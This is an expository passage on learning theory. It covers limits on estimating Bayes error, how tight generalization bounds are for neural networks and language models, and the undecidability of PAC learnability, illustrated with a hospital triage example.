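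More training data helps a classifier approach the Bayes error, and some learning programs converge to it on every population, but nobody can guarantee how quickly. Devroye (1982) proves this in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error for Finite Sample Size*. A developer may choose any limit on the excess over the Bayes error that shrinks to zero as the sample size *n* grows, however slowly. For example, the limit could be 1 divided by the number of digits in *n*, which is still one seventh after a million cases. For any learning program and any Bayes error strictly between 0 and 1/2, there is a population on which the program exceeds the limit at infinitely many sample sizes. As Devroye and Lugosi (1995) also state, this population stays fixed as the data grow, whereas the no-free-lunch theorem may need a new one for each sample size.

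No method of estimating the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve, is guaranteed to converge at a particular rate for every population. This matters because a good estimate would show when further training is pointless. *Lower Bounds for Bayes Error Estimation* (Antos, Devroye and Györfi, 1999) proves that for any estimator and any sequence of error bounds shrinking to zero, there is a population for which the estimator's expected error exceeds the bound at infinitely many sample sizes.

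When no record occurs twice, training data cannot distinguish a population with a Bayes error of zero from one with a Bayes error of 50%. In the first population, a coin toss sets a fixed label for each possible record, so all patients with the same record share a label. In the second, a fresh coin toss decides each patient's label. Without repeated records, data from the two populations look exactly alike. If there are a trillion equally likely records, a hospital would need about 1.2 million patients for an even chance of at least one repeat.

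Estimators can still work on populations where similar records have similar risks. But Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021) report in *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee* that researchers had usually compared these estimators only on synthetic data with known distributions.

### Do overlapping diagnoses make medical AI errors unavoidable?

In *AI's Errors May Be Impossible to Eliminate* (2025), an essay for The Conversation, Carlos Gershenson, who studies complex systems at Binghamton University, argues that health care datasets overlap too much for AI to be free of error, because different diseases share symptoms. He concludes that it is too early to let AI prescribe drugs without human oversight, and that human supervision may always be necessary where health is at stake.

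The essay draws on a study that he wrote with colleagues. Franco, Febres and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Misclassification*, define a "classificability limit", a ceiling on accuracy that no classifier can pass on a given problem. They present it as a measure based on entropy. To estimate it, they look at the cases nearest to each case and find the share $\hat p_\alpha$ of each class α among them. They then compare these shares with a reference quantity $\hat\rho_\alpha = \hat p_\alpha\, e^{\,1-\max_\beta \hat p_\beta}$. With that choice, the logarithms cancel:

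$$-\sum_\alpha \hat p_\alpha \ln\frac{\hat p_\alpha}{\hat\rho_\alpha} \;=\; \sum_\alpha \hat p_\alpha\,\big(1-\max_\beta \hat p_\beta\big) \;=\; 1-\max_\beta \hat p_\beta .$$

The remainder is the share of neighbours outside the most common class, which is an ordinary estimate of the local Bayes error. The proposed ceiling on accuracy is therefore 1 minus the Bayes error. It is a true ceiling for anyone who knows the population, but it isn't new. *Classification at the Accuracy Limit* (2022) already derived an accuracy limit from the probability of each class given the data, and *Data organization limits the predictability of binary classification* (2024) notes that overlap between two classes rules out perfect accuracy.

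Estimating the ceiling from data is harder. Franco and colleagues prove that their estimate converges to the true value as the data grow and the neighbourhoods shrink, if the class probabilities vary continuously. They give no rate of convergence, and none is possible without stronger assumptions. They also prove that with a finite dataset and continuous measurements, very small neighbourhoods push the estimated ceiling to 100%, while very large ones push it to the share of the most common class. For the hospital, the estimate could therefore lie anywhere from about 95% to 100%, depending on the neighbourhood size the analyst chooses.

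In experiments by Franco and colleagues, the estimates were usually close to the accuracy of the best models, but on several real datasets the models exceeded the estimated ceiling. The clearest case is a dataset of car evaluations in which six attributes fully determine the label. The true ceiling is therefore 100%, and even a small decision tree learns the rule, but the estimate was well below the models' accuracy. They blame the small number of cases and the way they measured the distance between records. Because models can exceed the estimate, it cannot be used to show that any particular medical error is unavoidable.

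Gershenson's essay also describes an attempt to predict which students at Mexico's national university would finish on time, using data on more than half a million of them. The best programs were right about 80% of the time. No program could be perfect with those inputs, because many students had identical records but different outcomes, though some of the remaining 20% of errors may have been avoidable.

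Gershenson is right that some errors will remain as long as the inputs overlap. The argument does not establish how many errors remain in any medical task, or that doctors would make fewer. A doctor who reads only the same record faces the same Bayes error. A doctor who can also examine the patient has more information, which is a better argument for human involvement than overlap alone, but an equally good one for giving the classifier more information.

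### Learning curves for one fixed population

The worst-case bounds may also be too pessimistic about learning itself, because a hospital does not face a new population each time it collects more data. Bousquet and colleagues fix the population first and then ask how fast the error rate falls as the number of cases *n* grows. They prove that, apart from trivial classes, there are only three possibilities. For some classes, the error rate can fall exponentially on every population, in proportion to $e^{-cn}$. For others, the best rate achievable on every population is 1/*n*. For the rest, the decline can be arbitrarily slow.

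The 181 whole-number thresholds belong to the exponential group. Let ε be the smallest error rate among the imperfect thresholds. The chance that any imperfect threshold classifies all *n* training cases correctly is at most 181 × (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as *n* grows.

Thresholds on a continuous scale only reach a rate of 1/*n*. Suppose we ask for the label of a patient at 100 beats per minute, then ask about 75 beats if the answer is "urgent" or 125 if it is "non-urgent", and continue in ever smaller steps. However long this goes on, every sequence of answers fits some threshold. Bousquet and colleagues call this scheme of questions an infinite Littlestone tree, and prove that a class has an exponential rate only if it has no such tree.

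A class can even have an exponential rate without being PAC learnable. One example has infinitely many clinics, where clinic *k* has *k* possible records. Only one unknown clinic has urgent patients, and any set of its records may be the urgent ones. The VC dimension is infinite because the *k* records of clinic *k* can have any labels. But the first urgent patient reveals the clinic, leaving finitely many possible rules. On any fixed population, the chance that no urgent patient has appeared yet falls exponentially with the number of training examples.

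These results explain why real learning curves can fall much faster than the PAC bounds suggest, but the hospital cannot use them to calculate a bound on its error rate, because the constant *c* depends on the population. With the 181 thresholds, the exponential fall begins only once *n* is well above 1/ε, and the hospital does not know ε. The theory also assumes that the class contains rules with error rates arbitrarily close to zero, which overlapping diagnoses prevent. Fixing the population does not always help either. *Strong minimax lower bounds for learning* (Antos and Lugosi, 1997) showed that for several common classes, including linear rules, every program has some fixed population on which its error rate keeps returning to the order of the worst-case bound as *n* grows.

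### Which assumptions about the population are enough?

The other reply to the no-free-lunch theorems is to assume something about the population. Valiant's original PAC model already includes the assumption that the true labels follow some rule in a known class. Servedio points out that there would be nothing to learn if a fresh coin toss decided every label.

Even a natural assumption about the data may be too weak to guarantee a low error rate. *An Impossibility Result for High Dimensional Supervised Learning* (Rohban, Ishwar and colleagues, 2013) studies two equally common groups whose measurements follow bell curves. The noise has the same known size in every direction, and the only unknown is the direction in which the groups' averages differ. The Bayes error is fixed and can be arbitrarily close to zero. If the number of measurements per case grows faster than the number of training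 cases, the worst-case error rate of every program approaches at least 50%, the same as guessing.

The best program here estimates the unknown direction by averaging the training cases, after reversing the sign of those from one group. Every extra measurement adds noise to that average. If the Bayes error is 1% and there are 200 training patients, the program's error rate is about 1.1% with 20 measurements per patient and about 30% with 20,000, as in a genetic test. Someone who knew the direction would still have an error rate of 1% in both cases.

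Further assumptions can lower the error rate again. If a few measurements account for most of the difference between the groups, a program can ignore most of the noise and approach the Bayes error. Rohban and colleagues also prove that some such restriction is necessary, because the 50% limit still applies under assumptions that leave any fixed fraction of all directions possible.

Lechner and Ben-David (2023), in *Impossibility of Characterizing Distribution Learning*, proved that no dimension can serve as a general test of which assumptions are strong enough, as the VC dimension does for classes of rules. Call a family of populations learnable if, for each accuracy and confidence level, some number of cases is enough for every member. Such a dimension would assign infinity to every unlearnable family and a whole number to every learnable one, and that number would determine how many cases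 are enough.

The proof begins by fixing the confidence level. Each value of the dimension, a whole number, then gives one curve showing how many cases are enough as the allowed error shrinks from 1 to 1/2, 1/3 and so on. These curves form a list *f*₁, *f*₂, *f*₃ and so on. The next step is to define a new curve whose value at an allowed error of 1/*k* is one more than the largest of *f*₁, …, *f*ₖ at that point. This curve eventually rises above every curve on the list. But for any curve, including this one, some learnable family needs an amount of data that grows at least as fast, so no list can cover every learnable family.

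Lechner and Ben-David also rule out a weaker kind of test, one that only separates learnable families from unlearnable ones. The test is a list of conditions, and a family is unlearnable if it meets all of them. Finitely many members of the family must be enough to show that it meets any one condition, just as finitely many rules are enough to show that a class shatters a particular set of records. The proof uses a sequence of unlearnable families that lie closer and closer to a single learnable one. It takes finitely many members that meet the first condition from the first family, finitely many that meet the second condition from the second family, and so on, and combines them. The combined family meets every condition, so it is unlearnable according to the test. But it is learnable, because for any allowed error, all but finitely many of the pieces are close enough to the learnable family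 not to prevent learning.

Mathematicians can still prove that a particular family is learnable, as they have for some restricted families in Rohban and colleagues' setting. A vendor who relies on such a proof also needs medical evidence that the hospital's patients belong to the family, whereas a test on held-out patients does not need that assumption.

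## How tight are the error bounds for large neural networks?

For large neural networks, error bounds based on training data range from meaningless to within a few percentage points of the measured error. How tight a bound is depends mostly on how briefly one can describe what the network learned from the data. In each comparison below, a held-out test set of similar size would give a tighter bound.

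### Describing a model in bits

The argument for the 181 heart-rate thresholds works for any finite class *H* that the hospital fixes before training. With |*H*| rules, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound limit the chance that any rule's training error and true error differ by more than *t* to $2|H|e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this equal to δ and solving for *t* gives a bound that holds for every rule at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

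$$|\text{true error}-\text{training error}| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This is the Occam bound, named after the principle that simpler explanations are better. If *b* bits are enough to write down any rule in the class, there are at most 2ᵇ rules, so ln|*H*| is at most 0.693*b*.

Suppose the hospital trains on 10,000 patients and sets δ to 0.05. A scoring sheet with ten small numbers might take 100 bits to describe. The bound on the gap between its training and true error rates is then √((69.3 + 3.7)/20,000), or about 0.06. If the sheet mislabels 4% of the training patients, its true error rate is at most about 10%. A network with a million 32-bit weights takes 32 million bits, and the same formula gives about 33, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The hospital would need about three billion training patients to reduce the network's bound to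 six percentage points. With 10,000 patients, the bound becomes meaningless once the description exceeds about 29,000 bits, or less than four kilobytes. For 10,000 held-out patients, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.4 percentage points, whatever the size of the network.

The descriptions can also have different lengths, as long as none of them is the beginning of another. Kraft's inequality, which Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) review in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, then implies that the values of 2^(−*ℓ*) add up to at most 1, where *ℓ* is the length of each description in bits. The hospital can therefore give each rule a share 2^(−*ℓ*) of the failure probability δ, which replaces ln|*H*| with 0.693*ℓ*. Rules with short descriptions get tighter bounds, even in an infinite class. The hospital has to fix the code before it sees the training data, because otherwise it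 could assign a one-bit description to whatever rule the training produced.

### Random labels and uniform convergence

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained networks with millions of weights on two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The networks fitted the training images almost perfectly and still did well on new ones. When the researchers replaced the true labels with random ones, the same networks fitted those almost perfectly too, with a modest increase in training time.

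*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) describes a similar experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, which were divided into two classes. A network with 600 hidden units was wrong on 0.1% of training images and 1.8% of test images with true labels, and on 0.7% and 50.8% with random labels.

A bound based on uniform convergence gives every rule in the class the same margin. If the bound also holds for every population, it must cover the network trained on random labels, so its margin must be at least about 50 percentage points. The network trained on true labels gets the same margin, although its actual gap is under two points.

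One response is to consider only the classifiers that the training program actually returns on the population in question. In 2019, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter gave an example in which even this fails. Each case has a clear signal and many measurements that are pure noise. The trained linear classifier is almost always right about new cases, but its weights retain a trace of the noise in each training case. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training case produces an equally likely dataset, which the classifier misclassifies. A uniform bound must cover this combination of classifier and dataset, so its margin is close to 100 percentage points.

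The example rules out one method of proof, and only in some settings. According to *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), later researchers recovered uniform convergence in similar problems, either by analysing a substitute for the trained classifier or by restricting the problem.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the single trained network with a probability distribution over networks. Before seeing the data, the developer chooses a distribution π over the weights, called the prior. After training, the developer chooses another distribution, *Q*, and the classifier draws fresh weights from *Q* each time it labels a case. Write $\hat e(Q)$ for its average training error and $e(Q)$ for its true error. With probability at least 1 − δ over the *n* training cases, every choice of *Q* satisfies

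$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat e(Q)\,\|\,e(Q)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi)+\ln(n/\delta)}{n-1},$$

where $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$ measures how far apart two error rates are. The bound on the true error is the largest value of $e(Q)$ that satisfies the inequality.

The term KL(*Q*‖π) is the average of ln(*Q*/π) over weights drawn from *Q*, and it serves as the description length. If *Q* puts all its probability on one rule, the term equals ln(1/π) for that rule, as in the Occam bound. If many settings near the trained weights work about equally well, *Q* can spread over all of them instead of specifying each weight precisely, so the term can be much smaller.

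Dziugaite and Roy first trained a network on 55,000 MNIST images in the ordinary way. They then replaced each weight with a normal distribution centred on it, and adjusted the centres and widths to minimise the bound. They centred the prior on the network's initial random weights, so the bound penalised only the distance the weights had moved. For the network with 600 hidden units, the KL term was 5,144, equivalent to about 7,400 bits, whereas storing its 471,000 weights at 32 bits each would take 15 million bits.

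The resulting bound on the true error was 16.1%, and for larger networks it was at most 22.3%. Dziugaite and Roy knew of no earlier meaningful bounds for networks with more weights than training images. But the randomized network's error on test images was only about 3.4%, and testing on 55,000 held-out images would certify an error rate of about 3.5% at the same confidence level. For the network trained on random labels, the KL term was about 201,000 and the bound was meaningless, as it should be.

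### Compression bounds

A compression bound applies the Occam formula to a network that developers have deliberately made small. They let training adjust only a few numbers, each of which shifts many weights in a fixed pattern. They then round those numbers to a few permitted values, encode the result and count the bits. Simply compressing the file of trained weights is not enough, because the weights contain random information left over from initialization and training, as *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) notes.

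In 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used compression to show, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of weights has an error rate of at most 16.6% on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) cites this figure in arguing that large networks generalize because training favours solutions that compress well. *Position* (2025), a critique of generalization measures, disputes this. Its audit of the compression bounds found that their size came mainly from errors introduced by rounding the weights, and that the complexity term hardly changed as the training set grew. The bounds may therefore be better evidence about the compression method than about why the original network works. A hospital that needs only a valid bound can ignore this dispute if it uses the compressed network.

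*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) gives some of the tightest recent error bounds for image classifiers. The table compares its 99%-confidence bounds and the earlier MNIST result with the bounds that held-out images would give for the same classifiers. The last column is calculated from the measured error rates.

| Classifier | Measured error | Bound from training data | Bound from held-out images |
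|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy, MNIST in two groups | 3.4% | 16.1% | 3.5% (55,000 images) |
| Bazinet and colleagues, PAC-Bayes, MNIST | 0.82% | 2.28% | 1.1% (10,000 images) |
| Bazinet and colleagues, compression, MNIST | 0.89% | 2.45% | 1.1% (10,000 images) |
| Bazinet and colleagues, PAC-Bayes, CIFAR-10 | 11.33% | 14.04% | 12.1% (10,000 images) |
| Bazinet and colleagues, compression, CIFAR-10 | 14.95% | 20.15% | 15.8% (10,000 images) |

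The newer bounds are tight largely because the researchers first trained each network on part of the data and used only the rest for the bound. The second stage changed the networks very little. The KL term was 4.68 on MNIST and 1.62 on CIFAR-10, and the compressed adjustments took up about 40 and 30 bytes, respectively. Nearly all the learning therefore came from the first part of the data, and the rest served almost as a test set.

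These bounds apply to the modified networks. To cover an ordinary network, Bazinet and colleagues used unlabelled images to bound how often it disagrees with a modified one. If the modified network errs on at most 3% of cases and the two disagree on at most 1%, the ordinary network errs on at most 4%. Using unlabelled data this way could suit a hospital that has many more patient records than reviewed charts. For an ordinary network with a measured error of 5.84% on CIFAR-10, the method gave an upper bound of 28.13% with PAC-Bayes and 35.06% with compression. The bound fell to 17.36% when they trained the substitute on a random subset of the data and certified it on the remaining images, but that is a test-set bound.

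Even the better figures would be of little use in triage, where labelling everybody non-urgent already gives an error rate of 5%.

Yang and colleagues estimate a network's description length without compressing its weights. They consider a sender who transmits the training labels to a receiver who already has the records and the training program. The sender encodes each batch of labels using the network trained on the earlier batches, and the receiver decodes them and repeats the training. The receiver ends up with both the labels and the final network, so the extra bits, compared with encoding all the labels using the final network, reflect the network's description length. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this estimate had a correlation above 0.9 with the gap between training and test error. It could help a developer compare networks, but the correlation does not guarantee any network's error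 rate.

### Bounds for language models

Language models have far more weights than image classifiers, and their error bounds too may cover only a compressed version of the model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that one of Lotfi and colleagues' bounds applies to versions of LLaMA 2 with weights rounded to two bits, not to the original model.

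*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the average number of bits a model needs to encode the next piece of text. For GPT-2 Small, the bound is 14.84 bits, compared with 15.62 for random guessing and 7.37 measured on the data. For the larger Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for random guessing and 6.43 measured. Both bounds use 200,000 samples, and with 32,000 the GPT-2 bound is worse than random guessing. If the loss on each sample were capped at 20 bits, a test on 200,000 independent held-out samples would give a margin of error of only about 0.05 bits.

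Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained bounds much closer to the measured performance. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-weight model, on tasks whose answers a program can check, including mathematics and database queries. The original model was fixed before this training, so the bound depends on how long a description the update to its weights needs, not the whole model. They first trained a large update, then trained a second model with very few adjustable numbers to imitate the result, and rounded each of those numbers to one of five levels. The size of the first update does not affect the bound, because only the final model has to be short to describe.

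At 95% confidence, the certified accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the compressed model's measured accuracy. It was also 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy, which is enough to show that the training helped on new tasks. However, the training sets contained 439,000 to 2.5 million tasks, and a held-out test of that size would have a margin of at most 0.2 points. Training accuracy was measured on a sample of 4,096 training tasks, and the same number of held-out tasks would have given a margin of about 1.9 points.

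The bound also requires the original model to be independent of the training tasks. If its developers had trained it on some of the same public questions, the proof would not apply.

### When no bound can be tight

Better mathematics cannot always close the gap between bounds and measured errors. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) studies methods that estimate a classifier's true error from the training data and the classifier itself. It assumes that the class of rules has a large VC dimension *d*, that there are at most *d*/2 training cases, and that some rule in the class labels the population perfectly. Under these assumptions, it proves that for every such method, there is some training program and population for which the estimate is off by about 1/8 or more, with probability close to one half.

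The proof compares two vendors. Suppose the class shatters a set of *d* equally common records, and coin tosses set their true labels. Vendor A's program returns a preset rule whenever that rule fits the training data, and the preset rule happens to be the true one, so the program's error rate is 0. Vendor B's program picks at random among all the rules that fit, and its error rate is about 1/4 or more by the no-free-lunch argument. Neither program makes any training errors, and the training data and returned rule have the same joint distribution for both. The method therefore cannot distinguish the vendors, and no single estimate is within 1/8 of both error rates. A few fresh cases usually would distinguish them, so the theorem does not apply to held-out tests.

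Knowing how the training program works removes this difficulty, because Vendor A's program is then recognizable. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that if a program learns certain populations well, nobody can accurately estimate its error rate on some others. Their main example uses parity rules, which label a record according to whether an odd number of certain yes-or-no answers are "yes". Two different parity rules disagree on exactly half of all possible records. When there are fewer training cases than answers per record, more than one parity rule can fit the data. A program that favours some of these rules has an error rate of 0% if it picks the true one and 50% otherwise. For the programs they study, any estimate is off by at least 25 percentage points with a probability of at least 14% on some population.

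These theorems do not show that a particular bound is loose for a particular network. The PAC-Bayes bound on MNIST is consistent with them, because it is informative for true labels and meaningless for random ones. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about which published bounds their results cover. They recommend that anyone proposing a bound for networks of this size state which populations or training programs it is meant for.

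Later work has identified some programs whose error rates can be estimated. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 result by Gastpar's group on programs whose classifiers change little when a block of training cases is removed. One can estimate such a program's error rate by training it on the remaining cases and testing it on the block. Feldman and colleagues also study classifiers that combine a simple rule with a memorized list of exceptions. A triage system of this kind would look up the correct label for any record in its training data and use the rule for all others. Its training error would always be zero, so the hospital could not use that figure to estimate the error rate on new records.

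One way to estimate the system's true error is to count the training cases whose record occurs only once and which the simple rule gets wrong, then divide by the total number of training cases. The estimate is accurate if the simple rule comes from a class whose VC dimension is small compared with that total.

They also give a simple example in which no estimate works. Suppose a program examines 2ⁿ + 1 yes-or-no measurements for *n* patients and picks the one that is most often "yes". In the population, one measurement is always "yes" and the others are coin tosses. With roughly 37% probability, exactly one of the coin-toss measurements also comes out "yes" for all *n* patients. The two measurements are then indistinguishable in the data, so the chosen one's true rate of "yes" is equally likely to be 100% or 50%.

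### The shortest possible description

Since shorter descriptions give tighter bounds, a developer would like to use the shortest one. The Kolmogorov complexity of a classifier is the length of the shortest program that computes it, in some fixed programming language. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) puts a version of this quantity, *K*(*h*), into the Occam bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier *h* satisfies

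$$\text{true error}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{K(h)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

No program can compute *K*(*h*) for every classifier. A developer could search for the shortest description by running every shorter program, but some of those programs never stop, and because of the halting problem, there is no general way to identify all of them. A developer can still run every program up to a certain length for a limited time. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) explains that the shortest description found this way gets closer to the true minimum as the limits increase. But there is no general way to tell when the search has reached it.

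Proving that no shorter description exists is usually impossible too. In the early 1970s, Gregory Chaitin showed that for any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, there is a number *L* such that the system cannot prove that any particular object has a Kolmogorov complexity above *L*. If it could for some very large *L*, a program could search the system's proofs for one showing that some object needs more than *L* bits, then print that object. The program would contain only a proof checker and the number *L*, which takes about log₂ *L* bits to write. For large enough *L*, the program would be a description of the object shorter than *L* bits, which contradicts the proof.

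Almost all long strings of bits have high complexity. There are fewer than 2ᴺ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than *N* − 10 bits, so fewer than one in 1,000 strings of *N* bits can have such a short description. But once *N* − 10 exceeds *L*, the system cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity of at least *N* − 10 bits.

Suppose a consultant claims that the hospital's million-weight network can never have a useful Occam bound with 10,000 patients, because its shortest description exceeds 29,000 bits. If *L* is below 29,000 for the consultant's formal system, the claim has no proof in that system, even if it is true.

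The hospital's guarantee does not require such a proof, because any actual description of the network gives an upper limit on its complexity. A longer description only makes the bound looser. Zhu and colleagues, for example, used the size of their compressed update, plus a small allowance for marking where the description ends. The bound is valid for any compression method that the developer chooses before seeing the training data, even if a better method exists.

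## Can a proof or a program settle whether a classifier can be learned?

Many classes of rules have a short proof that they can be learned. But no program can determine for every class whether it is PAC learnable, and some learnable classes can't be proved learnable from a given set of axioms. These results apply only when there are infinitely many possible records, and they concern classes of rules, not the error rate of a finished classifier.

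A two-label class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, so the question is whether a program or a proof can show that the dimension is finite.

### A class that is learnable only if a program stops

In *Undecidability of Learnability*, the first version of the paper mentioned earlier, Caro (2021) builds a class of rules from any computer program *M* that takes no input. The possible patient records are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each rule has a finite list of record numbers. A rule labels record *n* urgent if *n* is on its list and *M* is still running after *n* steps. It labels every other record non-urgent.

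Suppose *M* stops after three steps. The lists then affect only records 0, 1 and 2. Every labelling of those three records occurs, so the class has eight rules and a VC dimension of 3. In general, if *M* stops after *K* steps, the VC dimension is *K*. If *M* never stops, the lists affect every record, so the class shatters every finite set of records and its VC dimension is infinite. The class is therefore PAC learnable if and only if *M* stops.

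The class is computable because one program, given the number of any rule and the number of any record, always returns the label. It only has to run *M* for *n* steps and check the list. But learnability depends on whether *M* ever stops, and no finite number of labels can show that it doesn't.

Suppose a program *D* correctly reported, for every computable class, whether its VC dimension is finite. Given any *M*, another program could write the code for the corresponding class by combining *M* with a few fixed instructions, then pass that code to *D*. *D* would report "finite" if *M* stops and "infinite" if it runs forever. This would solve the halting problem, so *D* cannot exist.

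For example, let *M* check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742, is that no such number exists. The class built from this *M* is PAC learnable if and only if the conjecture is false. Searches have confirmed the conjecture up to 4 × 10¹⁸, so if the class is learnable, its VC dimension is at least about 2 × 10¹⁸. A learner would then need at least about 10¹⁸ training cases to succeed on every population, so knowing that the class is learnable would not help a hospital.

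A hospital would care more about whether the VC dimension is at most, say, 1,000. For these classes, a program can find out by running *M* for 1,000 steps. But suppose we reverse the construction, so that the lists count only after *M* has stopped. The VC dimension is then 0 if *M* never stops and infinite if it does, so no program can decide in every case whether it is at most 1,000.

Caro also studies teaching, where a teacher who knows the correct rule chooses the examples. One class with a VC dimension of 1 contains every rule of the form "urgent if the record number is at least *t*", plus the rule that labels nobody urgent. Records *t* − 1 and *t*, with their labels, are enough to identify the threshold *t*. But no finite set of examples identifies the rule that labels nobody urgent, because a threshold above all the records shown fits them too. The rule "record *n* is urgent if *M*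 has stopped within *n* steps" is an ordinary threshold rule if *M* stops, and otherwise labels nobody urgent. So even in this simple class, no program can always decide whether a finite number of examples is enough to teach a given rule.

### A class whose learnability has no proof

Caro's other construction starts from a formal system *F*. A program can list the theorems of *F* and number all pairs of them, so that record *n* stands for the *n*th pair. Each rule again uses a finite list of record numbers. If the first theorem in a record's pair is the negation of the second, the list determines the record's label. Otherwise the label is non-urgent.

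If *F* is consistent, it has no contradictory pairs, so the lists have no effect. The class then contains only the rule that labels everybody non-urgent, and its VC dimension is 0. If *F* is inconsistent, every statement follows from the contradiction, so infinitely many pairs are contradictory. The class then shatters every finite set of the corresponding records, so its VC dimension is infinite. This class is computable too, because a program can find the *n*th pair and compare the two theorems symbol by symbol.

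Suppose that *F* is consistent and contains enough arithmetic for Gödel's second theorem to apply. The class is then learnable, but *F* cannot prove that it is. The argument above shows that a finite VC dimension implies the consistency of *F*. A proof in *F* that the class is learnable would therefore yield a proof in *F* of its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

A simpler definition gives a class with the same property. The class contains only the rule "everybody is non-urgent" if *F* is consistent, and the rules for all finite lists otherwise. Some program computes the class in either case, but choosing the right one requires knowing whether *F* is consistent. Caro's definition avoids this difficulty because it provides a program for any *F*.

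The theorem shows that *F* cannot prove the class learnable, but *F* may still be able to refute it. For example, let *F* be elementary arithmetic plus the axiom that elementary arithmetic is inconsistent. If elementary arithmetic is consistent, then so is this system, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. But the system proves that its own class is not learnable, which is false. If *F* proves only true statements about whole numbers, it cannot refute learnability either, so the claim that the class is learnable is independent of *F*'s axioms.

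A stronger system may still prove that such a class is learnable. Set theory, for example, proves that elementary arithmetic is consistent, so it proves that the class built from elementary arithmetic is learnable. The hospital would gain little from this proof, because the only rule in the class labels everybody non-urgent.

### How undecidable is learnability?

Sterkenburg's *On Characterizations of Learnability with Computable Learners* (2022) uses Rice's theorem to give a shorter proof that learnability is undecidable. The proof starts with a numbered list of valid rules, such as all those that label only finitely many records urgent. Any program that prints numbers selects the class of rules with those numbers. Two programs that print the same numbers select the same class, so whether the class is learnable depends only on what the program prints. Some of these classes are learnable,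 such as a single rule, and others are not, such as the whole list. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide for every such program whether it selects a learnable class.

This works for any definition of learnability that some of the classes meet and others don't. It does not work for PAC learnability if the original list contains only intervals, which label a record urgent if it falls between two limits. Intervals have a VC dimension of 2, so every selection from them is PAC learnable, and a program that always answers "yes" is correct.

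Caro warns that a careless use of Rice's theorem would give a weaker result. If the input can be any program, the question includes whether the program describes valid rules, meaning rules that return a label for every record. That is already undecidable, for reasons unrelated to learning. Caro's proof avoids this problem by considering only programs that describe valid classes, and Sterkenburg's does so by starting from a list of valid rules.

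Undecidability also implies that the learnability of some classes can be neither proved nor refuted. If ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, could prove or refute the learnability of every class that these programs select, a program could decide learnability by searching through all proofs until it found the answer. Since no program can do this, Sterkenburg concludes that the learnability of infinitely many classes is independent of ZFC, provided that ZFC proves only true statements about whole numbers. If there were only finitely many such classes, a program could store their answers in a table and search for proofs about the rest.

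Logicians also rank undecidable problems by difficulty. Running a program can confirm that it stops, but no general method can confirm that a program never stops. Similarly, a search can confirm that a class has a VC dimension of at least 1,000 by finding 1,000 records that the class shatters, but it cannot in general confirm that no such records exist.

A finite VC dimension means that, for some number *d*, the class shatters no set of *d* records. Questions of this form, "is there a *d* such that something holds for all cases?", belong to a level that logicians call Σ₂. Schaefer proved in 1999 that PAC learnability is Σ₂-complete, which means that every question at this level can be translated into one about whether some computable class is learnable.

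Sterkenburg gives a short proof of this too. Given any program that prints numbers, the proof builds a class by adding the next rule from the full list each time the program prints a new number. If the program prints only finitely many different numbers, the class is finite and therefore learnable. Otherwise the class contains every rule on the list and is not learnable. Deciding whether a program prints only finitely many different numbers is a standard Σ₂-complete problem.

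Even a device that correctly answered every halting question could not decide whether a class is learnable. It could check whether the class shatters any single record, then any pair, then any three records, and so on. The answer eventually becomes "no" if the class is learnable, but otherwise the checks never end. Cipriani, Delle Rose and colleagues (2025), in *On statistical learning of graphs*, found the same Σ₂ level of difficulty when the rules to be learned are relabelled copies of an infinite graph.

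None of this applies to a neural network design whose weights have a fixed number of bits. Such a design can produce only finitely many classifiers, and the VC dimension of a finite class is at most the base-2 logarithm of its size. With a million 32-bit weights, the VC dimension is at most 32 million, so the class is learnable. Calculating the exact VC dimension may still take too long. Caro cites another result of Schaefer's, which shows that for classes described by small logic circuits, this calculation is at least as hard as any NP problem and probably harder.

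### Learnable classes without a learning program

The usual definition of PAC learnability treats a learner as any function from training sets to rules, even if no program can compute it. In 2020, Agarwal and colleagues introduced computable PAC learning, in which the learner must be a program that returns a rule for every training set, and each rule must also be a program. They found that some PAC learnable classes have no such learner.

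In one example, rule *i* labels record 2*i* urgent. It also labels record 2*i* + 1 urgent if program number *i* stops when given its own number as input. It labels all other records non-urgent. Each rule is computable because it labels only one or two records urgent. The VC dimension of the class is 1.

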